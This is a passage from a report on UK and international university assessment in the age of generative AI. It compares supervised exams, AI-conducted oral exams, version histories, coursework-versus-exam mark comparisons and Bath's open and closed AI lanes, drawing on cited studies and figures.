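"Conclusively" is a higher standard than the better-than-even probability a misconduct panel needs. But better detectors wouldn't overturn the conclusion, because even software that recognised AI wording perfectly would miss a student who took every idea from a chatbot and wrote it up themselves. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, notes that the research can't show how many students break the rules, because it consists of conversations and only 91 of the participants were students or student representatives.

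The regulator thinks secure assessment, held under conditions that prevent or control the use of AI, will often be the most effective kind. It gives exams, presentations, performances and practical work as examples. It also supports tasks that allow AI, if staff design them so that marks still reflect what students know and can do, and it expects every format to be accessible. A university that doesn't meet the regulator's requirements could face a fine, new conditions on its registration or the suspension of some public funding. McVitty accepts that universities are responsible for their standards, but objects that they need to know how to do all this and that most have little money for it.

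### Writing under supervision

In a supervised exam, somebody watches the student write, so the marker can largely assume the student wrote the answer and concentrate on what it says.

There is some evidence that supervision changes what students do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared the time students spent on maths word problems, which a chatbot could easily answer, and on graph problems, which it could not. After ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests (95% interval 6.5% to 16.3%), but did not change in supervised tests. Response times can't be used to identify who used AI, but a fairly small group could produce that fall. If AI users worked twice as fast and everyone else worked as before, about 18% of the answers would have to come from AI users.

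British universities are far from supervising every assessment. In 2024, Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, sent freedom of information requests to 120 of them for the think tank Policy Exchange. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*, 78% relied on remote online exams for marks that counted, and only 10% used online invigilation for all such exams.

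Supervised exams need rooms and invigilators, plus smaller separate rooms for students entitled to extra time or a computer. They also limit what a course can test. A student in a two-hour exam can't spend three weeks finding sources or rewrite a weak argument the next day. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) make the same objection in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* about their business course at New York University (NYU), where the questions most worth asking are about each student's own project and don't suit a timed exam with no materials.

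Timed writing is hardest on anxious students, slow writers and people working in a second language, who can take as long as they need over coursework. Some disabled students also use AI to plan, summarise or break a task into steps, and a closed exam takes that help away unless the university replaces it. Only two of the AI policies (4%) in an analysis published by Loughborough University explicitly named neurodivergent students. Many universities have separate rules on adjustments for disabled students, but students have to work out for themselves how those rules fit with the AI policy.

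Holding an assessment in an exam hall does not automatically keep AI out, because an invigilator who looks only for phones could miss a pair of smart glasses. Ofqual, England's exams regulator for schools and colleges, wrote to exam boards on 18 November 2026 about AI in coursework and the misuse of wearable technology (*Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026)).

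### Questions about the student's own work

An oral exam lets the marker follow up a weak answer, which is impossible with a finished essay. Ipeirotis and Rizakos turned to oral exams after students who had handed in thoughtful project reports often couldn't explain a single decision in them when questioned in class.

The usual objection to oral exams is the time they take, which was the most consistent complaint at a teachers' workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026). Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion cite an introductory computing course in *Explain Your Code* (2026) in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams. This took about 180 staff hours, or 17 minutes per student, with 10 of them spent on the exams themselves.

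AI can now do the questioning, and two universities have used it for marks that counted.

| Course | Examiner | Students | Length of each exam | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory computing | Staff | 628 | 5 minutes, twice | About 180 staff hours in total |
| NYU, autumn 2025 | AI, by voice | 36 | 22 minutes on average | $0.29 per exam for grading |
| NYU, spring 2026 | AI, by voice | 37 | 30 minutes on average | $0.96 per exam for grading |
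| Bar-Ilan University, Israel | AI, by text | 247 | Up to 16 minutes | At most $1.37 per exam on average |

The NYU figures exclude a $99-a-month subscription for the voice software. At full price, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for the first group of 36. Staff still had to write the questions and the marking scheme, which took four to eight hours for a new exam.

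Students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan could use AI to write their programs. Each student then took an exam in a recorded room with no invigilator, answering three questions from a language model about particular lines of their code. The questions became easier or harder depending on the student's answers. A second model graded the transcript, and a third rated the code without seeing the exam. The exam counted for 75% of the grade and the code for 25%.

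Sarne and colleagues found no correlation between students' exam scores and the quality of their code (−0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.06). The programs also did so well on automated tests that the test scores hardly distinguished between students. So staff could learn almost nothing from the submitted work about which students could explain it. Exam scores did correlate with students' average grades across the degree (0.42), which is some evidence that the exam measured ability. But this correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in those averages, and people who write clearly may do better on both.

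Whether an AI examiner grades fairly is less certain. Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared its grades with those of human examiners. At NYU, three models graded every exam, and in the first group Gemini's grades averaged 16.3 out of 20 while Claude's averaged 13.0. After the models revised their scores using one another's reasoning, all three agreed exactly on 74% of ratings, up from 29%. This made the grades more consistent, but sharing their reasoning could have led the models to the same mistake.

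Oral questioning measures understanding rather than authorship, and the Bar-Ilan system is meant to give a good mark to a student who can explain an AI-written program. Even before ChatGPT, many students struggled to explain programs they had written themselves. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which this was true of about a third of beginners whose programs passed automated tests. Markers don't need to guess who wrote a program if the mark is for understanding, but they do if the university uses the same conversation to investigate cheating.

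A prepared presentation is much weaker than an exam with follow-up questions, because a student can memorise an AI-written script. HEPI's *What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education* (2026) warns universities against simply replacing essays with presentations, since this can reproduce the same problem in another format.

Nervous students may say less than they know, and an examiner who can see and hear a student can't mark anonymously. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes earlier oral exams that teaching assistants ran for hundreds of computing students, whose stress fell after the first exam. A practice exam that doesn't count would therefore be an easy way to help. Bar-Ilan's format removed some other difficulties. Students typed their answers and could revise them before sending, chose Hebrew or English, and got three more minutes if they were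 entitled to extra time. They were sceptical of the AI exam at first but rated it more favourably after sitting it twice.

### Drafts and version histories

Drafts and a word processor's version history can help an honest student answer an accusation of using AI, and unlike an exam, they can cover weeks of work.

Writing histories give limited evidence of what a student knows. A history may show that someone typed the words over three evenings without showing where the words came from. A student can retype a chatbot's answer with pauses and corrections, and software can imitate this. As more students learn to do this, a natural-looking history will become weaker evidence of honest work.

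Reading the records takes time too. If a marker spent ten minutes on each history, a course of 300 students would need 50 hours on top of the marking. Software can pick out unusual histories, as it did on the programming course at Purdue, but staff still have to review them. Requiring a full history is also unfair to students who draft on paper, dictate, or write first in another language and translate. Their records can look like pasted text even when every idea and sentence is their own.

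A supervisor who meets the student several times during a project has much better evidence of who wrote the work than the submitted file can provide. The University of Melbourne's *Secure assessment* lists supervised student projects as a secure format if the supervision is sustained and structured, with checks and feedback along the way. This is probably the closest secure substitute for a dissertation, but it takes hours of a supervisor's time for each student.

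### Comparing coursework with supervised work

Most courses already have marks for both coursework and exams, so comparing them takes almost no extra work. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) proposes two measures. One is each student's average homework score minus their exam score. The other is the correlation between homework and exam marks across the class, which should be positive if homework still reflects what students can do alone.

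*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) applies a similar test to the marks of 59 students in a much-publicised course, apparently Roberto Serrano's at Brown. On the midterm, 54 of the 59 scored above 90. On the final, the same students' scores ranged from 0 to 95 and fell by an average of 47 points. The correlation between the two exams was 0.06, lower than in at least 95% of the simulated classes in which nobody had used AI and the final was harder for everyone.

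The correlation is weak partly because the midterm marks were so close together. Twenty-three students scored exactly 100, so the better ones could hardly stand out. Among the 36 who scored below 100, the correlation was still only 0.09, though a narrow range of marks can lower that figure too. Whatever the cause, a teacher could not have used the midterm to predict who would do well under supervision.

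The same comparison is poor evidence against an individual student. A fall from 95 to 50 could mean that the student used AI on the first exam, or that they panicked, fell ill or depended on notes they couldn't bring. Students who always do worse in exams would come under suspicion every year, as would second-language writers who do well when they have time to check their wording. The comparison is more useful for judging assignments. If marks on an unsupervised task no longer correlate with supervised marks, the department can stop counting that task without accusing anyone.

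### Should everything move into the exam hall?

In *Universities and AI*, an academic at Maynooth University in Ireland who blogs as telescoper (2026) proposes that no unsupervised coursework should count towards degree progression or final classification. The rule is simple, and students can't gain marks by breaking it. It also spares honest students from having to compete with undetected AI work.

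Chris Rust (2026) argues in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that a wholesale return to exams would be a mistake, because universities would be overturning decades of progress in assessment to make it AI-proof. The Guardian had summarised the regulator's advice as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations, but Rust points out that the regulator's report uses the word "traditional" only once, in a brief reference to Melbourne's list of secure formats. Rust also argues that exams needn't be traditional. The "formative baby" of the title is assessment that helps students learn, rather than certifying what they have learned.

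A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) considers exams a poor test of students' skills. The e-Assessment Association, the trade body for digital assessment, argues in *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* that universities should secure remote exams instead of going back mainly to in-person ones. The association has an obvious interest in that answer, but remote exams do help students who can't easily travel.

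Telescoper and Rust disagree less than they seem to, because coursework can help students learn without counting towards a degree. Students could still write essays and get comments on them. But many students put less effort into work that carries no marks, and some would still have a chatbot write it to save time. The strongest argument for keeping some marks for coursework is that they get students to do the reading and writing they learn from, and that argument fails if a model does both.

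Replacing essays with more realistic tasks doesn't solve the problem either. Kofinas, Tsay and Pike found that markers could not reliably tell students' work from ChatGPT's on "authentic" assessments, which imitate work outside the classroom. An assessment manager at the awarding body NCFE, quoted in FE Week, recommends this kind of assessment. Tasks designed around current models' mistakes can work until a new model stops making them.

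### Letting AI into some tasks

The University of Bath divides its assessments into two "lanes" so that it never bans AI and then relies on students working at home to obey. In the closed lane, AI is forbidden and staff set conditions meant to prevent its use. In the open lane, students may use AI, and some tasks require it, so markers have no reason to ask whether a model wrote a paragraph. Fern and Mason, who both work at Bath, explain that from the 2026/27 academic year the two lanes replace an earlier three-category system.

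Bath had to prepare its staff for the change. *Teaching in the Open Lane* (Mason, Piwek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 250 academics in 13 departments took part in workshops during 2025/26. Redesigning the assessments would be additional work.

Australian guidance had described a similar division by 2024. In Melbourne's version, the secure side includes invigilated exams, supervised projects, oral exams, musical and dramatic performances, and placements where somebody observes the student working. The English regulator cites Melbourne's list but lets each university choose its own formats, so two English universities could meet the same requirement with very different amounts of supervised work. Ofqual is being stricter about written coursework in new vocational qualifications. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports that Ofqual's head promised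 "far, far more scrutiny" of plans for such coursework.

A course can also connect the two lanes by letting students use AI on an assignment and then testing them on it. The Bar-Ilan course did this with oral questions. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a less labor-intensive version, in which students could use AI on their homework and then took short handwritten quizzes about it in class. Students' reported AI use on the first assignment was almost uncorrelated with their scores on the quiz that followed (r = 0.01). But there were only 14 students, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the result doesn't show that heavy AI use was harmless.

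Open tasks favour students who can pay for better models and can't show what a student can do alone, so it matters how a university combines the marks. Suppose open coursework and a secure exam each count for half of a module with a pass mark of 40. A student who gets 80 for coursework that a model largely wrote and 20 in the exam averages 50 and passes. The university can prevent this by also requiring a pass in the exam, but then a student who knows the subject and freezes in exams could fail the module because of a single exam.
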